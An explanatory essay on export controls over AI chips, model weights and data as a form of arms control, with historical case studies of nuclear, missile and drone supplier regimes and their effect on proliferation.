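# Export controls on AI chips, models and data as a form of arms control, and their effect on proliferation

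## What are component controls, and what does a reader need to know about AI to follow them?

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are national rules that bar firms and researchers from sending certain chips, chipmaking machines, software or trained models to certain countries or customers without a government licence. The best known are those of the United States, which since October 2022 has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, including chips made in other countries with American equipment. This is a component control, which restricts the parts, tools, software or data from which a state could build a weapon or some other military capability, rather than the finished weapon. Almost everything it covers is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a chip that can train a model to pick out tanks in a photograph can also train one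 to find tumours in a scan.

### Two ways to limit a military capability

The more familiar way is for states to accept limits on their own weapons. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* defines arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia capped the number of long-range nuclear weapons each could keep. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid the weapons themselves but not the technology behind them. When such agreements hold, it is mostly because each side fears that if it breaks the limit, the other will too.

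Arms control can also work by keeping the components of a weapon from others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does this in part, but the states that forgo nuclear weapons under it have agreed to do so. An export control doesn't need the receiving state's consent. A government restricts its own exporters, and the receiving state promises nothing and gets nothing in return. When several producing states apply the same control together, it is called a supplier control. The main forum for conventional arms and dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that draw up common lists and enforce them through national laws.

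Strictly speaking, the American chip rules fall outside Lamberth and Scharre's definition of arms control, because they are not based on an agreement with China. The two still discuss chip restrictions as a possible tool of arms control, because chips are easier to see and count than a weapon's software. A "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and a state could change the software the day after inspectors leave.

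### From the control list to the penalty

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods. BIS tells exporters to start from what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Exporters first have to establish whether the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules for these goods, apply.

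Next, the exporter classifies the item by comparing its specifications with the Commerce Control List, a set of numbered entries that each give a technical description. AI chips for data centres, for instance, come under entry 3A090. A product that matches no entry usually gets the label EAR99 and, according to BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, needs no licence in most situations. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry for the weights, or learned numbers, inside certain advanced AI models. A rule of November 2026 removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients.

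The exporter then checks the destination. BIS publishes a chart with countries down one side and reasons for control along the other, and an "X" in the box means that an item controlled for that reason needs a licence to go to that country. A separate group of countries, D:5, comprises those under an American arms embargo, including China. The end user matters too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself operates, so the rule covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. The intended end use can also trigger a licence requirement or a prohibition.

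An exporter who needs a licence and fits none of the standing exceptions applies to BIS, and the outcome depends largely on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they have no default answer. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips bound for China, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The applicant had to certify that the sale would delay no order from an American customer, that shipments to China and Macau would total no more than half of those to customers in the United States, and that the buyer would screen anyone who used the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before each shipment left. BIS expected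 about 100 more applications a year as a result, because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

Under the U.S. Code, anyone who wilfully violates export controls, tries to, or helps someone else to, faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual also faces up to 20 years in prison. BIS's *Penalties* also lists civil fines of up to $374,474 per violation (the January 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $50 million shipment of AI chips, the maximum would be $100 million. BIS can also take away an offender's export privileges, which effectively excludes them from the trade because other firms may not join in any export with a person under such an order.

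### Unlisted items, and exports that never leave the country

No list can foresee everything a weapons programme might buy, so catch-all controls require a licence for unlisted items based on their intended use. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) writes that these controls usually cover items intended for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. In the American version, whether exporters need a licence depends on what they know about the end use. The control is very broad, since it can cover even an ordinary pump or laptop, but a buyer can evade it by deceiving the exporter, who will then ship without applying for a licence.

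Sharing knowledge inside the United States can also count as an export. If a chip design company in California shows controlled design data to an employee from China who is on a work visa, American law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) define a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Object code, the compiled form that a machine runs but people do not normally read, does not count.

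The rule goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada would generally count as Canadian. Naturalised Americans and permanent residents of the United States are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. A similar rule applies outside the United States, where a foreign company that has lawfully received controlled American technology may need a further licence before sharing it with an employee from a third country.

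Fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, needs no licence, and neither does research that uses publicly available information, according to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. This large exemption matters a good deal for AI because AI researchers publish much of their work.

### The ingredients of an AI system

Today's AI systems learn from examples. In training, developers use chips to run a learning procedure on a body of data. The procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers over and over until the model performs well. Using the finished model on a new task is called inference. Both training and inference require computing power, or compute. The table lists the ingredients roughly in the order they are used.

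| Ingredient | What it is | Physical object or copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Programs with which engineers lay out the circuits of a chip | Can be copied, though vendors can withhold updates and support |
| Chipmaking tools | Machines that print, etch and inspect circuits on silicon | Physical object |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy | Physical object |
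| AI chips | Processors built for training and running models | Physical object |
| Data centres | Buildings that house, power, cool and connect AI chips | Physical object, but customers can use it from another country |
| Datasets | The text, images or recordings a model learns from, often with labels added by people | Can be copied |
| Algorithms | The procedures by which a model learns and makes predictions | Can be copied, and many are already public |
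| Model weights | The numbers a model has learned in training; whoever holds them and enough chips can run the model | Can be copied |

Export controls were developed for physical goods, and they work best on the physical ingredients of AI. Lamberth and Scharre call chips a "controllable physical resource". They argue that a restriction on chips can work even if some get past it, because a developer of leading models needs so many. When they wrote in 2023, it took thousands of chips running for weeks. Several stages of the supply chain, above all the making of chipmaking machines, also depend on a few producers, which gives a few governments leverage over everyone further down the chain. The United States therefore controls the machines as well as the chips, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised both sets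 of rules together.

Data centres complicate export controls because a customer in another country can rent the chips over the internet without the chips being moved. For years, a Chinese company could lawfully rent a chip that it could not lawfully buy. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the rule of November 2026 as closing that loophole. BIS (2026), which now writes "super intelligence (SI)" where most people write AI, presented the rule as treating remote access more like physical shipments. The rule still works by controlling shipments of chips. Morrison Foerster explain that a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

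Files are much harder to police. A dataset or a set of model weights sent abroad electronically doesn't pass through customs, and SIPRI says the authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove that a transfer took place. Some companies and researchers may not even realise that they are exporters. Nobody can recall a file once it has spread. Meta tried to limit who could use its language model LLaMA, but somebody leaked it on the message board 4chan.

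A leak of this kind also undercuts chip controls, because training a model takes far more computing power than using it once. A state that could never have trained a model may still be able to run it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that controls on chips may need matching controls on the most powerful trained models. Running one copy for one user takes little computing power, but a government that wants to run a model for a whole army, or thousands of copies at once, still needs chips in bulk. Better algorithms also weaken chip controls. The computing power required to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

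### What a control could reach on a drone

Suppose an arms maker wants a small drone that can find and follow armoured vehicles by itself. Its engineers collect thousands of images and label the vehicles in them. They download a publicly available recognition algorithm, use it to train a model on a modest number of AI chips, and copy the model's weights to a small processor on the drone.

Controls on advanced chips would barely affect this project. A model that only has to recognise vehicles is small, and its developers need far fewer chips than the developers of a leading chatbot. The algorithm is public, and most export rules exempt public material. The drone's processor may be an ordinary commercial part, but the kind of catch-all control that SIPRI describes would cover it if the drone were for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Controls are more likely to target the labelled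 images and the finished weights, although an employee could send either abroad in minutes. Many arms producers label their own data or commission a dataset for the purpose, and officials can tie such a dataset to a particular weapon more easily than they could a general collection of photographs.

A different approach is to limit the finished weapon rather than its components. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Inspectors could then check whether a drone carried a weapon without having to examine its software.

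### Three results that go by one name

The claim that a control "reduces proliferation" can mean that fewer states obtain a capability, that a rival obtains it later, or that a rival has less of it. Much of the argument over AI controls comes from people switching between these meanings, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

Limiting the number of states that obtain a capability is the classic aim of nuclear non-proliferation, where even a handful of bombs changes a country's position. Lamberth and Scharre had a similar aim in mind when they wrote that the chip controls, if successful, would "effectively lock China out of the most advanced AI capabilities".

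The two report that openly available equivalents of GPT-3, a language model, and DALL·E, an image generator, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Export controls did not cause these gaps, but the gaps suggest that the delay from a control could be measured in months. A delay of that length is much more useful to a leading government if it uses the time to prepare defences against the new capability.

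For AI, the most important result of export controls may be that a rival has fewer chips, since the number of chips a country has determines how many models it can train and how many copies it can run at once. BIS wrote the conditions of its January 2026 rule to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States, which assumes that China will have a good deal of computing power. The rule's cap on shipments, at half the American figure, makes sense only as a limit on quantity.

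A control can achieve one of these results and miss the others. A rival with a third as many chips as the leader may still train an equally good model in the same month, but run fewer copies of it. The rival may also build its own chip industry, and then the shortage lasts only until the new factories catch up. A shortage of data-centre chips hardly matters for something like the drone's targeting model, because an army that has trained the model once can put it on every drone it builds.

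## Why did governments turn from weapons to their components?

Between 1868 and 1936, the European powers signed agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, bombing from the air, submarines and warships. Lamberth and Scharre point out that these agreements limited what armed forces could build or how they could use it in war, but that governments did not try to stop the spread of the underlying science, such as chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

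Nuclear weapons gave governments a reason to impose controls at an earlier stage. The slowest part of building a bomb is producing the plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes special equipment that only a few countries could supply. In the 1970s those countries began to agree on lists of equipment whose export they would control, and exporters of other sensitive goods later did the same.

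### What the supplier groups list

| Group | Began | What it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | Nuclear material, and equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Similar nuclear goods, plus dual-use goods such as certain machine tools and high-strength metals |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients of chemical weapons, dangerous biological agents, and equipment such as fermenters |
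| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Long-range missiles and drones, with their engines, fuels, guidance systems and materials |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional weapons, and dual-use goods such as electronics, computers, lasers and sensors |

The Zangger Committee calls its list a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement that the buyer accept international inspections. The NSG also has a trigger list, and in 1992 it added a second list for dual-use goods. MTCR members are strictest about complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and about their major subsystems. They have more freedom to approve sales of smaller parts and materials.

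Many of the goods on these lists have everyday uses, as do some others that the groups worry about. In June 2026 the Australia Group (2026), made up of 42 countries and the European Union, called for strict controls on exports of chloropicrin. Farmers use it to fumigate soil, but it is also a choking agent, and the group expressed grave concern about its alleged use against Ukraine. Wassenaar covers the widest range of goods. Its Munitions List has 22 categories of items designed for military use, and a separate list covers dual-use goods, according to *General Debate Statement*, a speech by the head of its secretariat (Molnár, 2026).

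None of these groups can order a member to refuse a sale. They decide by consensus, and SIPRI describes their lists as politically rather than legally binding. Members enforce the lists through their own laws, as do a growing number of countries outside the groups.

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official history, CoCom's 17 members decided that its East-West focus no longer made sense. They closed it in March 1994 and let Russia into the talks on a successor the following year. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* adds that each country would now decide for itself what to export, and no country could veto another's sales. CoCom's list of atomic energy goods went to the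 Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

### Applying the conditions for arms control to a weapon and a chip

Component controls were therefore well established before anyone worried about military AI. AI strengthened the case for them because a weapon's software makes it autonomous, and inspectors can't count software. Lamberth and Scharre set out the conditions under which arms control tends to succeed. States have to want the limit, and it has to be feasible. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier and longer study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains these conditions in more detail.

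Whether states want to control a weapon depends on how useful it is compared with how horrible they find it. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but states have mostly given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are so much more useful to them. Autonomous weapons are poor candidates for control because the leading military powers expect to gain from them, even though many people find the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill repugnant. AI chips would be even worse candidates if every state had to give them up, since they are not horrible and most of their uses are civilian. An export control avoids this difficulty because the government that imposes it keeps its own chips, though its companies lose some sales.

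The feasibility of arms control depends first on whether the limit is clear. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only in projectiles, so the chlorine that Germany released from canisters at Ypres was technically legal. Flat bans have generally held up better in war than rules with exceptions. A flat ban on autonomy is hard to write because many weapons already do some things by themselves. For a chip, officials can set a performance limit and compare it with the manufacturer's specifications. But the manufacturer may then design a chip that falls just below the limit, much as the canisters fell outside the ban on projectiles.

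States must also be able to keep to the limit and check that others do. In August 1940, German bombers that had flown off course hit central London. Britain responded by bombing Berlin, and both sides soon abandoned the restraint they had shown towards each other's cities. A fault in an autonomous weapon could cause a similar accident. To check the software, Lamberth and Scharre suggest installing devices that alert inspectors whenever a state changes it, or building the permitted code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. The alert devices would need technology that did not exist when they wrote, and a routine update on the eve of a conflict might look like cheating. Inspectors can at least count chips, although they cannot tell from a chip how its owner is using it.

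An agreement is also harder to reach when more states must join it. Many countries can build a drone that picks its own targets, but the most advanced chips depend on equipment from a handful of countries. Lamberth and Scharre thought that an attempt to "bottle up" AI as a whole would probably fail, but that states could restrict specialised chips, particularly if a banned capability required them.

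The last condition limits how much chip controls can do about autonomous weapons, because a drone's targeting model needs few advanced chips. Governments chose a component they could control, but chips were not the component autonomous weapons depend on most.

### Talks on autonomous weapons, and the state of Wassenaar

States have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already bans blinding lasers and restricts several other weapons. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Two months later, CCW members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama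 had proposed that they start negotiating rules.

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text changed on the last night. At around two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

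On 21 November, the members ended their talks by promising to work out an instrument by 2028, but they left open whether it would be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding deal in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That seems generous, since the two-year mandate doesn't commit any member to limit anything.

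Restrictions have much more support at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states backed a resolution there, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the main producers of autonomous weapons might refuse to join. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted by CNAS, argues that it would be hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stayed out.

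Wassenaar has a similar problem, because Russia is one of its 42 members and can block changes to its lists. In 2025 Russia vetoed several proposed additions, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. In response, a growing number of states and the European Union adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed at Wassenaar. Members can still agree on less contentious changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that they revised entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

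WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls, reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia. This would remove Russia's veto, but the remaining members would still have to agree unanimously, and China would still be outside. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists China, Israel and Belarus as notable non-members. Wassenaar's next annual meeting was due in December 2026.

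### From stopping many states to staying ahead of one

Even without the Russian veto, the Wassenaar Arrangement would be poorly suited to the American chip controls, because its members promised in its founding text that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". The nuclear, chemical and missile groups also set out to keep certain weapons from any state that might seek them, although in practice their members watch some buyers much more closely than others.

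The chip controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 aimed instead to preserve a lead over competitors. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough, and that in advanced chips the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. The main competitor was China, which had nuclear weapons and already had a large AI industry, so there was no hope of keeping it from having AI at all. In this respect the chip controls are closer to CoCom, which targeted a single bloc of rivals, than to the groups that came after it.

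Governments can also bargain over a lead more easily than over a ban. In November 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. This was part of a trade truce in which China suspended some of its own new controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS eased its review policy for such chips in January 2026.

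There may be sound reasons for deals that allow chip sales in return for a share of the revenue, but they make the purpose of the controls less clear. If a chip is too dangerous for a rival to have, taking a share of the revenue doesn't make it safer. The deals make more sense if the aim is to manage the size of a lead, because a government can then decide how much of it to trade for something else. The Chinese government has to assume that Washington could reverse any concession, which gives it a reason to invest in its own suppliers even while it is allowed to buy.

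### Is this arms control at all?

One view is that chip controls are economic competition rather than arms control, because they lack the reciprocity that arms control depends on. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of states' compliance with the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that reciprocity was the key to compliance and that "unilateral restraint is rare". The United States has accepted no limit on its own computing power, so China has nothing to reciprocate.

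Those who define arms control broadly can reply that it has long included restrictions on supply. CNAS counts non-proliferation regimes as a type of arms control because they aim to prevent access to the technology behind a weapon. Lamberth and Scharre also cite the MTCR as a successful informal agreement, although the countries whose missile programmes worried its members had not joined it. If an arrangement among exporters of missile parts counts as arms control, it seems that one among chip exporters should too.

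The reply works for controls that several governments agree on, but less well for a rule that the United States sets alone. It also leaves out the treaties behind most of the older lists. The two nuclear groups support the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Australia Group supports the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons. Most of the countries these lists affect have renounced the weapons, so a buyer who evades the controls may well be breaking its own promise. No country has renounced AI chips. Unless the two sides agree on limits, as some researchers propose, the controls have to work against a buyer that has no obligation to the seller and every reason to evade them.

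### What makes a component controllable

How well a control can work against an unwilling buyer depends on five properties of the component. One is having few suppliers, because then only a few governments need to act together. The enormous cost of a chip factory limits the number of producers. Lamberth and Scharre note that subsidies tend to raise that number, since both the United States and China are paying for new factories at home.

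The component should also be easy to track. Officials can follow a large machine from factory to customer and check on it later. A single AI chip is small enough to smuggle in a suitcase, but a data centre with thousands of them is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling.

An export control is of little use if the buyer can easily find a substitute. A developer who can't buy the best chips may be able to use more of the weaker ones, write more efficient software or download a model that somebody else has trained. Each of these has drawbacks, and the control is useful only if they are large enough to change what the developer can do.

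Foreign availability is a separate problem, in which the buyer gets a comparable product from a supplier outside the control. A control can itself cause this. In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre warned that makers of chipmaking machines had a financial incentive to redesign their products without American technology so that they could keep selling in China, which was importing more than $400 billion worth of chips a year.

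Finally, a component is easier to control if it becomes obsolete slowly. A strong steel for uranium centrifuges is about as useful to a bomb programme now as it was thirty years ago, so its entry on a control list can stay the same for decades. Today's best AI chip will be ordinary in a few years. When Lamberth and Scharre wrote, the American controls affected only about 1% of the Chinese chip market, a share they expected to grow as leading chips became commonplace. A government can raise the performance limit and let its rival buy better chips, or leave it in place and block more and more everyday trade. But rapid ageing also helps the government imposing the control, because any chips the buyer has stockpiled or smuggled in soon become outdated too.

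## Did controls on nuclear, missile and drone components stop proliferation?

Centrifuge parts become obsolete so slowly that a buyer has decades to learn how to make them. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a thin rotor at very high speed. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and the lighter ones, which can sustain a chain reaction, collect nearer the centre. Each centrifuge separates the two only slightly, so an enrichment plant passes the gas through hundreds or thousands of centrifuges.

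The United States has had an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, this did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from stealing it. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His agents then bought parts from Western firms, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network also sold centrifuge technology to other countries, including Iran and Libya.

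### Could most states build a centrifuge anyway?

Controls failed to stop Pakistan, and R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once advised the State Department on non-proliferation, thinks tighter ones would not have worked either. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that an exporter could control. He studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He also drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

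Kemp argues that centrifuges became easier to make because workshops everywhere improved while the basic design stayed the same. Building one in the 1950s required the best manufacturing tools of the day. That stopped being true in the 1970s and 1980s, just as the supplier groups were drawing up their control lists. Running a research programme remained difficult. Kemp thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly because of their own political and bureaucratic institutions, although controls made those weaknesses worse. He would keep some controls because they still hinder states that want higher-performance centrifuges or a different way to make nuclear weapons.

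Other researchers put much more weight on foreign supply. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* describes diverted foreign technology as prominent in the known cases of nuclear proliferation, and counts all of those cases as failures of export control. The Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010) summarises an event at which Matthew Kroenig and David Albright discussed the states, firms and illicit networks that help would-be nuclear powers, which rarely build a programme alone. *Trick of the Trade* (2020), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found that Pakistan's and India's foreign buying networks were both larger than anyone had documented.

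The size of these networks doesn't refute Kemp, because a state may buy a part abroad to save time even if it could make the part itself. It does suggest that imports save a programme time or money, and that losing them would therefore delay it or make it more expensive. C4ADS also found the networks more visible in public records than earlier studies had suggested. Foreign orders can reveal a programme, whereas Kemp warns that a secret, home-built centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect. A control that leads a state to stop buying abroad may therefore leave other governments knowing less about what it is doing.

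The number of states with centrifuges is also a poor guide to the number that want bombs. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but did not go on to build nuclear weapons. Kemp attributes such restraint mostly to international norms and to the economic and security ties that a country would put at risk by building a weapon.

It is harder to establish how long the controls delayed proliferation. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) rates nuclear denial as the most effective kind of technology denial because a few suppliers control the technology and act together. That rating is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself began in response to a failure, India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. A scholarly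 roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF also raises the problem of separating the group's effects from those of tougher American sanctions on countries seeking the bomb, which appeared at about the same time.

### The end of Condor II

The usual example of a success for the MTCR, the suppliers' group for missiles, is Condor II, a missile that Argentina developed with Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s. According to a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an earlier arms embargo had made a domestic missile programme more urgent for Argentina. When Argentina went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, France stopped all arms sales to it, leaving its forces with five Exocet anti-ship missiles for the entire conflict. The Argentine air force dropped a short-range design and set out to build a missile that could carry 500 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the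 islands from the mainland.

Argentina could not do this alone. Iraq agreed to provide just over three-quarters of the money, more than $3 billion. More than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms contributed expertise, and a Swiss company managed the technical work. German and French companies worked on guidance, and an Italian one supplied motors. The project was unusually vulnerable to export controls because the governments that founded the MTCR in 1987 had authority over many of the project's suppliers.

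The United States was already pressing European firms to withdraw. In 1988 it charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, with conspiring to export missile materials, and he later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds of a carbon composite used in rocket nozzles. Egypt left the project in 1989. Owen Sirrs, a historian of missile programmes cited by NTI, concludes that the indictment of Helmy and his associates essentially broke up the network.

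Iraq also stopped paying in 1989, after the war with Iran had drained its finances. Argentina's inflation reached 40% a month that year. A dummy test in 1988 had revealed serious technical faults, and the guidance system still did not work properly. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimates that Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to finish the missile without its partners.

Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989 and wanted closer relations with Washington. President Bush's administration told him Argentina could lose American credits if it kept the Condor II missile. Work on the missile still continued for nearly two years after Menem took office, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Argentina eventually sent components to Spain and the United States for destruction, and in 1993 it joined the MTCR. In return it gained access to American computers, nuclear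 technology and aircraft guidance systems. Condor II never made a full flight test.

In September 1992 an unnamed American official told reporters that the missile's demise was "directly attributable" to the MTCR (Gomez 1992, *Official Notes Success of 1987 Missile Control Regime*). A critical article from the Arms Control Association describes the regime's achievements in limiting such missiles as "minimal at best and dubious at worst". The official was surely claiming too much, since the project lost its main source of money and its political support within about two years. But the controls probably mattered more than the critic allows. Argentina hadn't mastered guidance, and it was losing the foreign firms that might have fixed the faults. The project was therefore unfinished, and expensive to finish, when a president willing to trade it away took office.

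### India's cryogenic engine

In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet space agency's commercial arm, for two complete cryogenic rocket stages, an option on three more, and the technology to build its own. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both of which have to stay extremely cold, and it can lift heavier satellites than an ordinary engine of similar size. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article, puts the contract's value at about $120 million.

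The United States objected that this would break the MTCR guidelines, although neither the Soviet Union nor India was a member. In May 1992 it banned trade with both organisations for two years. An Indian official said the engine was for launching communications satellites, but the State Department's spokesman replied, "There's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes". *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (Scherr, 1992) reported that Washington offered to consider waiving the penalties if the deal ended. The United States also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, access to the commercial launch market and a part in the International Space Station. These were worth far more than the Indian contract. In July 1993 Russia told India it could no longer transfer the technology. It supplied seven ready-made engines instead, according to an article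 in an Indian military journal (Thakur, 2014).

ISRO's chairman promised an Indian version of the cryogenic engine by 1997, while its scientists privately expected to need at least ten years. It took twenty (Frontline, *Russian route*, 2014). The first engine caught fire in February 2000, less than 14 seconds into a ground test. ISRO first tested an engine successfully two years later and ran a complete stage for its full flight time in 2007. The first flight, in April 2010, failed because a fuel pump malfunctioned. Later that year, ISRO's head did not rule out asking Russia for more help (Clark, *India may seek international help on cryogenic engine*, 2010). The Indian engine first put a satellite into orbit on 5 January 2014.

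The denial delayed India by at most two decades. India would have needed some years to build the engine even with full Russian help. In the meantime, it flew six rockets with Russian upper stages, though four of those launches failed. ISRO had also abandoned an engine of its own design when it signed the Russian contract. The Space Review points to another setback in 1994, when Indian authorities arrested Nambi Narayanan, the scientist leading the engine programme, on spying charges that later proved false.

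India also had somewhat more outside help with the engine than the word "indigenous" suggests. ISRO already had some Russian drawings and data, and it copied the basic design of the Russian stage. It bought special materials from Russia until 1996, imported equipment for joining the engine's metal parts and hired a German company to set up a plant for liquid hydrogen. The denial deprived India of instruction in building the engine, but India could still buy much of what it needed to learn on its own.

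The military benefit of denying India a cryogenic rocket engine is doubtful. India's long-range missiles use solid fuel, and Ghoshal argues in *India's GSLV Mark III* that it would have made little sense to base one on a cryogenic engine, which requires elaborate fuelling before launch. By 2018 India had tested a missile with a range of 3,500 to 5,000 kilometres. The engine fell under the MTCR's strictest rules because its total impulse, or thrust multiplied by burning time, was about fifty times the limit, but withholding it mainly slowed India's satellite launches. Thakur mentions reports that the United States also had commercial reasons, since a cheap Indian launcher would have competed with American ones.

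### Armed drones find other sellers

India had to build its engine because nobody else would sell it the technology, but countries that wanted armed drones in the 2010s could buy them from China, which is outside the MTCR. The regime's strictest tier includes large drones such as the American Reaper, and the United States supplied armed versions only to a few close allies, including Britain. It turned down or stalled requests from Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and all three bought armed drones from China.

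Turkey, which had also failed to get armed drones from the United States, built its own. Its Bayraktar TB2 carries far less than 500 kilograms, so Turkey, an MTCR member, could export it widely without breaching the regime's strictest rules. The regime's designers had chosen 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly that much, but a much lighter load can destroy a tank.

The TB2 did depend on foreign parts, in particular a Canadian camera that finds targets and marks them with a laser. Canada suspended exports of the camera in October 2020, after reports that Azerbaijan was using the drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, and cancelled the permits the following April. But the Turkish company Aselsan was already developing a similar camera, and the TB2's manufacturer was testing it on the drone within weeks of the suspension. Canada lifted its restrictions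 in early 2024, after Turkey had approved Sweden's entry into NATO. By then the control was more useful for bargaining with Turkey than for limiting its drones.

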